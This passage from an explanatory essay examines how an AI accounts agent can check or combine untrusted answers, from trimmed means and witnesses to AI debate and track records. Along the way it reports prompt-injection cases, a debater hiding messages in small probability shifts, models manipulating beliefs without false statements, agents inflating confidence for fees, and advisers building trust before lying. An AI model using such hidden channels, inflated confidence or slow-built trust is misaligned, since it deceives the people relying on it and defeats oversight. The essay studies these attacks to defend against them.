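| 20% | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.35 |
| 37.5% | 0.50 |

Even with no corrupted experts, the agent's guaranteed accuracy is only that of a single expert, because all the experts may make the same mistakes. When 37.5% of the experts are corrupted, the agent can guarantee no better accuracy than a coin toss, and above that share the best rule ignores the experts.

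The agent has to choose k, but a moderate mistake isn't disastrous. Guo and Kong show that the extra regret grows roughly in proportion to the error in k. With 100 experts, ten of them corrupted, the worst-case regret is 0.225 if the agent drops ten reports from each end, 0.26 if it drops twenty and 0.28 if it drops none.

The distance between forecast and truth is a poor measure of loss for the accounts agent, because it treats a needless manual check and the payment of a forged invoice as equally bad. If 99% of invoices are genuine, an agent that calls every invoice genuine does better by this measure than one that trusts an expert who is right 80% of the time.

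Squared loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily, which changes the best rule. The forecast still ignores the k highest and k lowest reports, but it never reaches 0% or 100%. With ten corrupted experts among 100, and equal chances of yes and no, it stays between 22.5% and 77.5% even when all 100 agree. The agent also needs to know how accurate the honest experts are and how common each answer is. Guo and Kong prove that without any of this information, the agent can do no better than always forecasting 50%.

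If the agent knows that 1% of invoices are forged, the formula gives a 0.29% chance of forgery when 90 or more of the 100 experts say that an invoice is genuine. This is just above the 0.25% at which paying stops being worthwhile. In this worst case, the 100 answers multiply the odds that the invoice is genuine by 3.4, while a yes from one expert known to be honest would multiply them by 4.

To test the rule under less extreme conditions, Guo and Kong trained 100 image classifiers to decide whether a picture belonged to a particular class, such as cats. Each classifier learned from a random 20,000 of the 50,000 training pictures in a standard collection. They then added adversaries that always contradicted the honest majority or answered at random. Against the contradicting adversaries, their rule for squared loss had the lowest regret, but a simple majority vote came close. A randomised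 version of the trimmed mean and the majority vote were each right about 96% of the time. Against a few random adversaries, plain averaging did better than their rule, which was more cautious than necessary. The adversaries could change only their own answers, so the test did not cover doctored pictures, which would reach all 100 honest classifiers.

The guarantees disappear in more general settings, such as when experts report probabilities and may differ in how much they know. Suppose one honest expert knows the truth and says 100%, the other honest experts know nothing and say 50%, and a single adversary says 0%. The agent sees one 100%, one 0% and many 50%s whichever answer is true, so it can do no better than 50%, however many honest experts there are. With m possible answers, m − 1 adversaries are enough to have the same effect. Invoices can easily fit this pattern because often only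 the supplier knows whether it sent one, so a forger who can pose as the supplier doesn't need to corrupt anyone else.

### When most of the sources are corrupted

Suppose the company collects 100 quotes to find the fair price of a spare part, and only 30 of them are honest. It sees 30 quotes near €40, 30 near €55, 30 near €70 and ten scattered ones. An attacker can copy the way honest quotes vary, so any of the three groups could be the honest one, and no single estimate is safe. But 100 quotes can't contain more than three separate groups of 30, so the company can list three prices and be sure that one of them is about right.

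*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) proves that if a share α of the data is honest, a fast algorithm can produce a list of about 1/α candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. This works because corrupted data must either resemble the honest data, and so do little harm, or differ from it and form a separate group. As the honest share falls, the error grows roughly in proportion to 1/√α.

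The company can then use a few trusted judgments to choose from the list. For the spare part, one call to the manufacturer might be enough. Charikar and colleagues expect that about log m trusted data points are enough to identify the right one of m candidates, so doubling the list adds only a fixed number of checks.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, apply the idea to rating a large collection of items when most of the raters may be colluding against the manager. The manager wants to find the best items and can rate a few personally. The reliable raters, a fraction α of the total, roughly agree with the manager, so they form one large group with similar preferences. At most 1/α separate groups of that size can exist, and the manager picks the one that best matches their own ratings.

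In practice, two raters have almost never rated the same items, so the algorithm can't compare them directly. It fills in the missing ratings by assuming that a few patterns explain most of the ratings. It also lets each rater mark only a fixed share of items as the best. Otherwise, a spammer who gave half of the items top marks would have more influence than an honest rater who gave them to one in ten.

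The manager's own ratings are essential. Without them, an adversary could create false raters who behave exactly like the reliable ones but with the items shuffled, and both groups would look equally consistent. The manager should also rate last, so that the adversaries can't adapt to those ratings.

Steinhardt and colleagues prove that neither the manager's work nor each rater's grows with the number of raters, provided that the number of items grows no faster. The work required can still be impractically large. If 30% of raters are reliable and the manager wants to choose 10% of the items, with an average quality at most 0.1 below that of the best 10% on a scale from 0 to 1, the formulas give about 1,000 ratings for the manager and 3.7 million for each rater, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the requirement for raters is probably higher than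 necessary, but that the manager's is close to the minimum. The proof also assumes that reliable raters make independent errors.

Later work extends these results in two directions. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) shows how to learn a simple kind of classifier from labels when most of the people supplying them are adversarial. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, improve the accuracy of the list. With about 1/α candidates, even the best one may be more than a standard deviation from the truth. They prove that a longer list can bring the error below any chosen ε (here a distance in standard deviations, not a corrupted share), and that the list needs about

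exp(log²(1/α) / ε²)

candidates, apart from a constant factor in the exponent. They also prove that no method can manage with a substantially shorter one. If a quarter of the data is honest and that constant is 1, an error of half a standard deviation takes about 2,000 candidates. An error of a tenth takes more than 10⁸⁰, so the improvement is mainly theoretical when the agent needs high accuracy.

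Whether untrusted data are worth using depends on how many quantities the agent wants to estimate. For one price, about four trusted quotes alone give an error of half a standard deviation, and the untrusted quotes add little. For 1,000 quantities, the agent would need about 4,000 trusted reports if it used nothing else. With Chen and colleagues' method and enough untrusted data, it would need about 30, again ignoring constant factors.

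If one text has corrupted every source, none of the sources are honest and the list might not contain the truth. Choi and colleagues' hidden sentence produced thirty identical scores of 5, so the mean, the median and the trimmed mean are all 5, and 5 is the only candidate on the list. A trusted reviewer who scores the manuscript independently could find that 5 is wrong, but would have no other candidate to choose.

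## Can an answer be checked instead of trusted?

Every method of combining answers needs some honest sources. An agent can manage without them if the oracle has to return evidence with its answer. Suppose the agent asks whether 8,051 is a prime number. If the oracle only answers "no", the agent has to trust it, but if it also says that 8,051 is 83 × 97, the agent can check by multiplying. Evidence that makes an answer easy to check is called a witness.

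When an answer comes with a witness, the agent can check the answer without trusting the oracle's motives. No two whole numbers above 1 multiply to a prime, so nobody can produce a witness for a false "no" to "Is this number prime?" An attacker who controls the oracle can still deny the agent an answer by making the oracle refuse or return two numbers with the wrong product, which the agent will reject.

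The agent is therefore guaranteed not to accept a false answer, but it may not get an answer. Williams (2011), in *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound*, makes this distinction when defining a checker for computer programs. The checker must give the right answer if the program is correct, and either the right answer or "fail" if the program is faulty. This is a good trade-off for the accounts agent, because a false acceptance costs €6,000 and a missing answer costs €15.

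In general, a gatekeeper that never approves a harmful plan must reject some safe ones. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) considers a gatekeeper that approves an AI agent's plan, written as a program, only if the plan comes with a certificate that the gatekeeper can verify in finite time. The paper proves that no finite set of rules can certify every safe plan. For example, a plan might run a long computation and open a vault only if the computation ends. That plan is safe exactly when the computation never ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a computation ends.

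### Checking a product without multiplying

Freivalds' test, published in 1977, is a simple example of a check that costs less than the work. Suppose an oracle claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B, each a square table of numbers with n rows. The textbook way to multiply them takes about n³ multiplications. The agent can check the claim more cheaply:

1. It draws a random list r of n zeros and ones.
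2. It multiplies B by r, and then A by the result.
3. It multiplies C by r, and rejects C if the two results differ.

Each round takes about 3n² steps, because the agent only ever multiplies a matrix by a list. A correct C always passes.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). The true product has rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the oracle returns C, which has 13 in place of 12. If r is (0, 1), the agent gets (6, 12) from A and B and (6, 13) from C, so it rejects C. If r is (1, 0), both calculations give (4, 10) and the agent misses the error. Two of the four possible lists reveal the error.

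A wrong C passes each round at most half the time. The difference between C and the true product has some entry d that isn't zero. Suppose every number in r is fixed except the one that multiplies d. Changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the result for that row by d, so at most one of the two values can hide the error. Twenty independent rounds therefore miss an error less than once in a million. With 1,000 rows, they take about 60 million steps, compared with a billion multiplications by the textbook method.

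If the agent could check invoices this way, it could easily deter forgers. A forger who spends €20 per attempt for a chance at €6,000 would lose money on average if the agent ran nine rounds of checking. If each attempt cost only €1, thirteen rounds would be enough.

The agent must draw r after the oracle has committed to C, because an oracle that knew r in advance could put its errors where r has zeros. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) describes a standard substitute for cases where the two sides can't exchange messages. It computes the random numbers by applying a cryptographic hash function to the input and the claim, so changing C changes r unpredictably. But an attacker can try many versions of C in private until one passes, so twenty rounds would no longer be enough.

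Until recently, it was unclear whether checking would always be faster than multiplying. Many researchers expected that someone would eventually multiply matrices in little more than n² steps. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the fastest possible method takes about n^2.25 steps (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Checking is therefore guaranteed to be faster by a factor of about n^0.25, ignoring constant factors. That is only tenfold for 10,000 rows, but the methods in everyday use are much slower than the best possible one, so checking usually saves more in practice.

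### A proof that software can check

OpenAI's proof is itself an answer with a witness, a version in the language Lean that lets software verify every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it. In December, *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reported rebuilding the Lean proof and running it through two separate checkers, one in C++ and one in Rust, so a mistake in one checker alone would not have let a false step through.

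A proof check covers only the statement it is given. Maier notes that the Lean version deals with methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the theorem in the paper also allows division. The gap is small for this result, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division doesn't change the exponent over infinite number systems. But an attacker could exploit such a gap by supplying a valid proof of a slightly different claim, so someone the agent trusts must write or read the statement.

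The checker also has to be right. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) describes a checker for software that simplifies programs in Scratch, a visual programming language. The researchers attacked it in ways such as adding an undeclared second change to a permitted one. They also removed some safety conditions, which produced 79 rewrites across 300 projects. Of these, 18 changed what the program did, and the full checker rejected all 18. That is encouraging, but a test on 300 projects can't rule out a false acceptance on another.

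### Getting right answers from a faulty program

*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) developed the general idea of program checking. A checker takes a black-box program and one input, and may also run the program on other inputs. It either certifies the answer for that input or declares the program faulty. Rerunning the program can take longer than solving the problem directly, so *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* instead requires evidence that reduces the total work.

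Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, went further and used a faulty program to get right answers. Their method works for functions with a suitable structure. The simplest are linear functions, for which f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). To find f(x), the agent draws a random r, runs the program P on x + r and on r, and subtracts:

P(x + r) − P(r).

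Suppose the program should multiply a digit by 3 and keep the last digit of the result, but it returns 5 instead of 2 for an input of 4. Asking about 4 repeatedly will always produce 5. Instead, the agent draws r = 3 and asks about 4 + 3 = 7 and about 3. The program correctly returns 1 and 9, and 1 − 9 = −8, which becomes 2 after adding 10. Only r = 0 and r = 4 lead the agent to ask about the faulty input, so eight of the ten possible draws give the right answer.

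The same reasoning gives a general bound for a program that is wrong on a share ε of inputs. Since r is random, x + r and r are each equally likely to be any input, so each answer is wrong with probability ε, and the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2ε. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) gives the example of a program that is wrong on one input in five, which produces a wrong difference at most two times in five. The agent can repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the most common result. About 100 repetitions reduce the error to roughly 2%. If the program is wrong on only 5% of inputs, five repetitions reduce it to below 1%. At ε = 1/4 the bound reaches one half, and repetition is no longer guaranteed to reduce the error.

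Repetition works here because the agent asks different questions in each attempt, so a fault at x no longer makes every answer wrong. Multiplying two numbers takes four questions instead of two, since the agent must split both numbers. Warmbrand's version therefore requires a program that is wrong at most one time in 16, so that all four answers are right at least three quarters of the time.

The agent first has to establish that the program P is mostly right. It can draw random pairs of inputs and check that P(x₁) + P(x₂) = P(x₁ + x₂). A program that always returns 0 passes this test, which is the usual weakness of consistency checks. Blum and colleagues therefore also check that increasing the input by 1 changes the answer by the right amount.

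### A liar who adapts

The 2ε bound assumes that the program's faults are fixed before the agent draws r. A program that chooses its answers after seeing the questions can be wrong much more often. It can answer every test question correctly, then, once the agent starts using it, add 1 to its answer about x + r and answer correctly about r. Every attempt then gives f(x) + 1, so the repetitions agree on a wrong result. *Program Result Checking against Adaptive Programs and in Cryptographic Settings* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1989) treats adaptive programs as a separate problem.

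Later work studies adversaries that adapt but can change only a limited number of answers. In *Property Testing with Online Adversaries* (2023), the adversary watches the questions and corrupts more of the stored answers as the questioning continues. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024) shows that asking only about uniformly random inputs removes most of the adversary's power. If the agent asks q such questions, with N possible inputs, and the adversary can change t answers per question, the chance that the agent ever receives a changed answer is at most q²t/N. With a trillion possible inputs, 1,000 questions and 1,000 changes per question, this bound is 0.1%.

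But this adversary has to change an answer before it knows the agent will ask for it, whereas an injected instruction can influence the answer to the question the model is reading. The method also has to disguise the question. There is no obvious way to add a random r to an invoice so that the model judges two unrelated documents and the agent can work out the verdict on the original from the results.

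### Which questions about documents can the agent check?

Some questions about documents do have cheap checks, provided that ordinary software carries them out:

| Claim | Witness | Check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email contains a certain sentence | The sentence and its position | Compare the characters | Whether the sentence is true |
| The invoice matches an open order | The order number | Look it up in the company's records | Whether the records are right |
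| The items add up to the total | None needed | Add them | Whether the prices are fair |
| The email doesn't mention a new bank account | None | Read the whole email | – |
| The supplier did good work | None | – | – |

A quotation check catches a sentence that the quarantined model invented, but a sentence that the sender hid in white type would pass because it is in the file. The software should therefore compare the quotation with the text a person would see. It should also send the trusted agent only a yes or no, because the sentence itself may contain an injection.

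The agent can check that something is in a document much more easily than that it is absent. If the model reports a change of bank account, it can cite the line, but if it reports no change, somebody has to read the whole document to check. Absence can be easier to check when the data are sorted. For example, if invoices 1041 and 1043 are next to each other in a sorted register, invoice 1042 is not there. This check doesn't work for emails and contracts, which aren't sorted by meaning, so a summary of them can consist entirely of accurate quotations and still leave out the most important paragraph.

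A check can't establish that a document is honest either, because it only compares the answer with the document, and the forger wrote the document. Judgments of quality, such as a score of 8 out of 10, also have no witness, although parts of them may. For example, an AI reviewer that finds an arithmetic error in a paper can show the line, and anyone can redo the sum.

A company can often replace an uncheckable question with a checkable one. Instead of asking the model whether an invoice is genuine, the agent can ask for the order number, look the order up, compare the supplier and the amount, and pay only into the account in the supplier register. Suppose 1% of invoices are forged, and 70% of genuine invoices pass this check while the rest go to staff. The company then gains about €10.40 per incoming invoice, compared with €12.31 if it pays whenever the model answers yes to the original question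 and 3% of forgeries get a yes. But the €10.40 doesn't depend on how often forgeries fool the model, so the order check is the better policy once more than about 6% of forgeries get a yes.

This check assumes that forgers can't match an open order. A forger who has seen the company's orders could match one, but the money would go to the real supplier, who can return it. An employee who can create false orders and register false suppliers would defeat the check completely.

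### Questions the oracle can't prepare for

An interactive proof replaces the written witness with an exchange of questions and answers, which can help with claims that something is not the case. For example, if two networks of points joined by lines are the same network drawn in two ways, the witness is a list that pairs up their points. If the networks are different, there may be no obvious list to show. *Automatic Proof of Graph Nonisomorphism*, by Cohen, Knopper and Murray, presents a program that writes out a proof for such cases, because a user who knows nothing about a remote machine can't trust its bare yes or no.

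The agent can also test the claim by secretly picking one of the two networks, shuffling the names of its points, showing the oracle the result and asking which network it came from. A sufficiently capable oracle can always tell if the networks differ, but if they are the same, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either and the oracle can only guess. If the agent repeats the test twenty times, picking and shuffling afresh each time, an oracle making a false claim has less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly every time, however powerful it is.

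Researchers have extended this approach to very hard computations, and Hirahara (2015) recounts in *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* that it also produced new program checkers. All of these methods need a claim with an exact mathematical meaning, and nobody has such a definition of a genuine invoice, let alone a good paper.

### Setting two oracles against each other

Hirahara shows that an agent can do more with two oracles if it knows that at least one is honest, meaning right about every input. When the oracles agree, their answer is correct, so the agent only has to find out which one is honest when they disagree. Hirahara proves that this is possible for some problems that have no checker, assuming that two classes of problem that most researchers believe to be different really are different.

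Suppose two models give different totals for a million payments. The agent can settle the disagreement by asking each model for the subtotals of the first and second halves. Each model's subtotals must add up to its own total, so the two sets of subtotals must differ for at least one half. The agent picks that half and divides it again. After about 20 steps, the dispute is about a single payment, which the agent can look up. The model with the right total wins because it can give correct figures at every step.

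With more than two oracles, the agent can pick two that disagree, examine the point on which they differ, discard the loser, and repeat until only one answer is left. If the agent can settle each dispute reliably, one honest oracle among a hundred is enough. A majority vote would need 51 honest oracles because it only counts answers.

AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, applies this idea to questions that are too large for a human judge. Two models argue for opposite answers and narrow the disagreement until the judge can settle it. For documents, debate helps most with omissions, because an opponent can quote a sentence that a summary left out, even though nobody can show that a summary left nothing out. Software confirms that the quoted sentence is in the original email, and an employee reads that sentence instead of the whole email. A dishonest opponent could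 raise constant false alarms, but that would only waste staff time.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a version of debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2024. One model goes through a long procedure and states the probability of each result at every step. Some steps may depend on human judgment. The other model can challenge any step, and the first challenge ends the debate. The judge then examines only that step, by collecting fresh samples of the result and comparing them with the stated probability.

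The number of samples doesn't depend on the length of the procedure, which is the method's great strength. But the formula requires at least about 20 million samples, even when small errors have little effect on the outcome. The constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, and a practical system might need far fewer samples. Still, a judge who has to consult people cannot settle many disputes this way.

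A dishonest debater can also build an argument with so many steps that an honest opponent knows something is wrong but can't find the faulty step. According to Holland and colleagues, a 2025 method called prover-estimator debate handles such arguments without requiring the honest side to have much more computing power, but only under assumptions about how stable the argument is.

Their own objection applies even if the debate always ends with the right verdict. A debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe can choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, without proving the neglect. Whenever several answers would pass a check, an attacker who can't get a false answer accepted can still choose among the true ones. In their mathematical model, a debater shifts each stated probability slightly to convey a hidden message. Shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points hardly affect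 who wins, but the information they carry adds up.

In practice, this channel seems less worrying than the bridge. At that size, ignoring constant factors, the debater would need about six million steps to reveal much. Holland and colleagues also show that a judge can detect persistent shifts by comparing many steps, though this takes more work. But choosing which true facts to mention takes only one step, and they cite work from 2026 in which language models manipulated beliefs without making directly false claims.

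Debate also needs at least one honest debater. If the same hidden passage in the forger's email persuades both models, they agree that the invoice is genuine and there is no dispute to settle. If only one is persuaded, they usually disagree about whether the supplier sent the invoice, which the agent can settle only by asking the supplier.

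## Does a record of good answers justify trusting the next one?

Even when the agent can't check an answer, it often finds out later whether the answer was right. For example, if the agent pays a forged invoice, the real supplier eventually asks for its money. The agent can therefore record how often each source has been right and rely more on those with better records.

### Learning which source to follow

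Suppose that each day N sources answer the same new yes-or-no question. The agent hears their answers, gives its own and then learns the truth. Computer scientists call this learning from expert advice. If all the sources are bad, the agent will do badly too, so it aims to make only a few more mistakes than the best source, which it can identify only in hindsight.

If one source is certain never to be wrong, the agent can drop every source at its first mistake and follow the majority of the rest. Each time the agent errs, at least half of the remaining sources go, so with 100 sources it makes at most six mistakes. But if the best source slips once, the agent loses it for good. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, proposed a more forgiving method:

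1. Every source starts with a weight of 1.
2. The agent gives the answer whose supporters have the larger total weight.
3. When the truth is known, the agent halves the weight of every source that was wrong.

Charikar (2013), in *Learning from Experts*, derives the guarantee in a few lines. Let M be the number of mistakes the agent makes and m the number the best source makes. Whenever the agent errs, sources with at least half of the total weight were wrong, and halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total. The total starts at N, so it ends at no more than N(3/4)^M. The best source alone still has a weight of (1/2)^m, so

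(1/2)^m ≤ N(3/4)^M.

Taking logarithms gives

M ≤ (m + log₂ N) / log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41(m + log₂ N).

Sauerwald, in *Learning with Experts*, works through ten rounds with three sources. The first four are:

| Round | Weights | Answers | Weighted majority | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | yes, yes, no | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1/2 | no, yes, no | no | yes |
| 3 | 1/2, 1, 1/4 | yes, no, yes | no | no |
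| 4 | 1/4, 1, 1/8 | no, yes, yes | yes | no |

In round 3, the second source outweighs the other two because of its better record. Over all ten rounds, the weighted majority makes five mistakes and the best source makes three, while the bound is eleven. A plain majority vote would have made four, so weighting doesn't always help over a short run.

A weighted vote helps most when the majority of sources are bad. Suppose an attacker controls 99 of 100 sources and the other is always right. A plain vote could be wrong every time, but the weighted vote makes at most 16 mistakes, no matter how many questions are asked. The proof doesn't depend on where the answers come from, so the bound holds even if the attacker knows the method.

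The attacker can still make the agent wrong every time by arranging for sources with just over half of the weight to be wrong. An agent that instead follows one source, picked at random in proportion to the weights, would be wrong only about half the time in such rounds. Charikar shows that if this agent also multiplies the weight of a mistaken source by 3/4 instead of 1/2, it makes at most about 1.15m + 4 ln N mistakes on average.

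### When an adversary corrupts part of the record

The weighted-majority bound allows for the worst in every round. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, studies a milder case, in which each source has a stable average loss and an adversary alters the losses by a limited total, C. Losses in each round lie between 0 and 1, and Δ is the gap between the average losses of the best source and the next best. Regret is the agent's total loss minus that of the best source. Ito proves that a relative of weighted majority called Hedge keeps the regret to the order of

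log N / Δ + √(C log N / Δ),

and that no method can do better by more than a constant factor. The agent doesn't need to know C.

With ten sources and a gap of 0.05, the regret, ignoring constant factors, is about 46 with no corruption, 114 when C is 100 and 725 when C is 10,000. The bound in a 2020 analysis by Amir and colleagues grew in proportion to C and would exceed 10,000 in the last case.

The two analyses define regret differently, and the right definition depends on what the attacker did. Ito counts losses after corruption, which makes sense if the attacker caused the sources to give wrong answers. If the attacker only falsified the record, for example by persuading staff that a genuine invoice was forged, the original losses matter instead. Regret that grows in proportion to C is then the best possible.

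Because Ito's upper and lower limits match, later work can improve only the constant factors in this setting. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, extend the idea to a related problem in which a learner sees only an expert's choices, like a junior doctor watching a senior one. Their method keeps the learner's total shortfall below a fixed limit however long the learning continues, and one version tolerates some corruption.

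When sources share an input, regret also does not measure the most important failure, in which one text fools all of them. The best source is then as wrong as the agent, so the agent's regret is zero however much the company loses.

### Many small successes and one large loss

These guarantees limit the number of mistakes, or losses of limited size, and the attacker can still choose when the mistakes happen. Sixteen mistakes are tolerable on €15 decisions, but on €6,000 invoices they would cost €96,000.

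A good record can even prolong the damage. Suppose source A has been right about 100 small invoices and source B has been wrong about 20 of them. A now has about a million times the weight of B. If A starts lying and B becomes perfect, the agent follows A through 20 wrong answers before the weights are equal. Those 20 mistakes are well within the guarantee, which allows about 50 when the better source in hindsight has made 20.

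Littlestone and Warmuth describe a variant that recovers faster because it never reduces a weight that is already below a small share of the total. If that share is 1%, A loses its lead after seven wrong answers. At €6,000 each, those answers would still cost €42,000 unless the company also capped how much money each one could release.

Ordinary statistics has the same weakness. About 1,200 correct approvals in a row would give the company 95% confidence that the error rate among approvals is below 0.25%, the threshold for paying a €6,000 invoice. But that inference holds only if the next invoice is a random draw from the same mixture as the first 1,200, and an attacker can wait for an invoice that doesn't meet this condition.

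### Building trust in order to exploit it

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain. The other person can show reliability only through actions, and so benefits from building a reputation by giving accurate and valuable information. The paper also describes when that person benefits from exploiting the reputation.

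A record may then reveal little. Suppose a hostile source can betray the company only once, because the company will never use it again. Each month the source judges one invoice, equally likely to be for €600 or €6,000, and there is a 10% chance that the company drops the source for an unrelated reason. Lying about a €600 invoice earns the source €600, while waiting for a €6,000 one is worth about €4,900 on average, so the source tells the truth about every €600 invoice.

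A patient hostile source would answer questions about €600 invoices just as an honest one would, so by Bayes' theorem a hundred correct answers don't change the odds that the source is honest. If hostile sources were less patient and lied about one small invoice in ten, twenty correct answers would multiply the odds of honesty by about eight. Starting with small stakes therefore screens out impatient cheats, but a patient one will wait to lie until the company raises the stakes.

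Deception can also increase gradually as trust grows. In one policy that *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) examines, a seller passes off a bad product as good with probability r/α, where r is the buyer's current trust on a scale from 0 to 1 and α is a constant. If α is 2, the seller passes off 10% of bad products as good when trust is 0.2 and 45% when it is 0.9. A buyer who relied on a lying rate measured while trust was low would later greatly underestimate the deception. The paper assumes this policy instead of deriving it from the seller's interests, so the example illustrates the danger but doesn't show how common it is.

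The delegation game of Arghal and colleagues gives a reason to expect something similar. In this game, an agent that values future fees exaggerates its confidence more often as the user's trust grows, and does so every time once its reputation is strong enough. The record is also incomplete, because the user sees how a task turns out only if she delegates it. An agent that expects to fail can keep the failure off its record by admitting low confidence.

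A record of accurate answers may not carry over to a setting with different incentives. Arghal and colleagues asked a language model multiple-choice mathematics questions, first directly and then in a game that paid it for being hired. When it claimed at least 90% confidence, it was right 86.8% of the time outside the game and 74.0% inside it. A user who had tested the model only outside the game would have trusted its confident answers inside the game too much.

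### An honest source that reads hostile text

A quarantined model is usually a different case, because it fails when it reads text that someone wrote to make it fail. It has no plan to betray the company, and it would handle a €6,000 invoice the same way as a €600 one if both were ordinary mail. Its record on adversarial text is therefore the one that matters.

For the accounts agent, this is the difference between t, the probability that a genuine invoice gets a yes, and s, the probability that a forged one does. Suppose the model has handled 1,000 invoices and rejected all ten forgeries among them. The company knows t quite precisely. But even if next year's forgeries are like these ten, the 95% upper limit on s is about 26%, above the 23.5% at which the model starts to lose money, and another 10,000 genuine invoices would not lower that limit.

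The two cases also call for different responses to a wrong answer. If the source is hostile, the agent should stop using it. If a hostile text misled an honest source, the agent should distrust the sender and anything else derived from that text. Replacing the source may achieve little in that case.

Weighted majority doesn't make this distinction, which an attacker could exploit. Ten easily made forgeries designed to fool one honest model would cut its weight by a factor of about a thousand, giving more influence to sources the attacker can control. Separate records for known and unknown senders would help, as long as software identifies the sender by something a forger can't copy.

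### Planted questions

The company can also test a source by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows. Staff might forge some invoices and see whether the model approves them. The company learns the result at once, whereas a real forgery may go unnoticed for months. The test also supplies examples of forgeries when real ones are rare.

Planted questions are good at revealing carelessness, a model that got worse after an update, or a known attack that still works. If the model rejects all 100 planted forgeries of one kind, the company can be 95% confident that the model would approve fewer than 3% of that kind. But the company learns little about how the model would handle wording that a forger invents next month. Hired attackers are a better test because they can adapt, but their failure doesn't prove that a more persistent attacker would fail.

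Planted questions work against a hostile source only if it can't recognise them. Reviewers who used a language model didn't know about the hidden instruction in the ICML papers, so it exposed them. The planted questions must also cover the cases in which the source would want to lie, because a source that is waiting to lie about a €6,000 invoice will pass any number of €600 tests.

Even perfectly disguised tests can fail to catch a lie before it does harm. If one in five large invoices is a planted test, a source's first lie about a large invoice has a four in five chance of being about a real one. In that case, the company will discover the lie because it has lost the money.

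### Comparing advice with the agent's own judgment

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how well language models resist a bad adviser, and whether an explicit estimate of the adviser's intent helps. Six models each attempted three kinds of task:

- finding a safe download for a video game among real websites, some of which spread malware (four tasks);
- choosing the best of several second-hand listings, one of them a real scam (ten tasks);
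- choosing which of four proposed code changes fixes a security flaw (ten tasks).

A separate model, GPT-5, had the right answer and sent the agent a suggestion before each decision. The suggestions were meant to help in one condition and, in the other, to steer the agent away from the best choice or towards the worst one. When the task was to buy a classic car, for example, a malicious message praised a convertible offered at half the usual price.

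Without an adviser, the models solved 71.2% of the tasks on average. Good advice raised this to 91.1% and malicious advice lowered it to 30.6%. Models that did well alone were not reliably better at resisting malicious advice. It lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 70% to 60% on the code tasks, but from 75% to zero on the websites.

The models could often tell that the advice was bad. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate suggested actions from −1 (works against the goal) to 1 (ideal), the models gave malicious suggestions an average of −0.47 and good ones +0.54. The researchers conclude that the models followed bad advice out of misplaced trust, even though they could judge its quality.

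Their method therefore separates the judgment from the persuasion. One query extracts the suggested action from the message. A second, which doesn't see the message, gives the action a value v. A third picks an action without any advice. Ordinary software then updates λ, an estimate between 0 and 1 of how useful the adviser is. It treats (1 + v)/2 as the likelihood of that value if the adviser is benevolent, calculates the probability P of benevolence by Bayes' theorem, and moves λ part of the way towards it:

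new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (P − λ).

If the adviser suggests a different action from the one the agent would choose, the agent follows the adviser only when λ is greater than τ, an estimate of how often the agent is right without advice.

| | Solved with malicious advice | Solved with good advice |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| A warning that the advice may be manipulative | 48.7% | 75.5% |
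| Robinson and colleagues' method | 66.9% | 73.9% |

With the method, the agent performs much as it does alone, whichever adviser it has, so it avoids most of the harm but also gives up most of the benefit. If all failures are equally bad, these averages imply that an unprotected agent does best when fewer than about 32% of advisers are malicious, ignoring all advice is best above about 39%, and the method is best only in between. These limits are rough because they come from just 24 tasks. In practice, failures are rarely equally bad, and the case for caution is stronger if following malicious advice is far worse than missing a good deal.

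The results provide little evidence about track records. In the listing and code tasks, the agent makes only one decision, so it has no earlier advice to judge, and its protection came from judging the current suggestion. In these tasks, λ starts at 0.5 and can only move to a value between 0.25 and 0.75. With τ set to 0.2, below that range, the agent always followed the adviser, and solved every task with good advice and none with malicious advice.

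Each adviser also kept the same aim throughout, so nobody tested one that builds trust and then starts giving harmful suggestions. Under the formula, such an adviser would probably succeed. After five suggestions that the agent values at 0.8, λ reaches 0.94. If the sixth is harmful and the agent values it at −0.8, λ falls only to 0.81. That is still above a τ of 0.7, so the agent would follow the suggestion anyway. Trust would have grown more slowly in the website tasks, where models valued even good suggestions at only 0.05 on average. A simple safeguard would be to reject any suggestion with a clearly negative value, whatever the adviser's record.

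The accounts agent can't use the method as it stands. It would have to judge the invoice both to make its own choice and to value a suggestion, and it hasn't read the invoice. It could instead compare the quarantined model's verdict with the order records, and ignore the model's history of good answers whenever the two disagree.

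## What do tests on AI agents show about the cost of caution?

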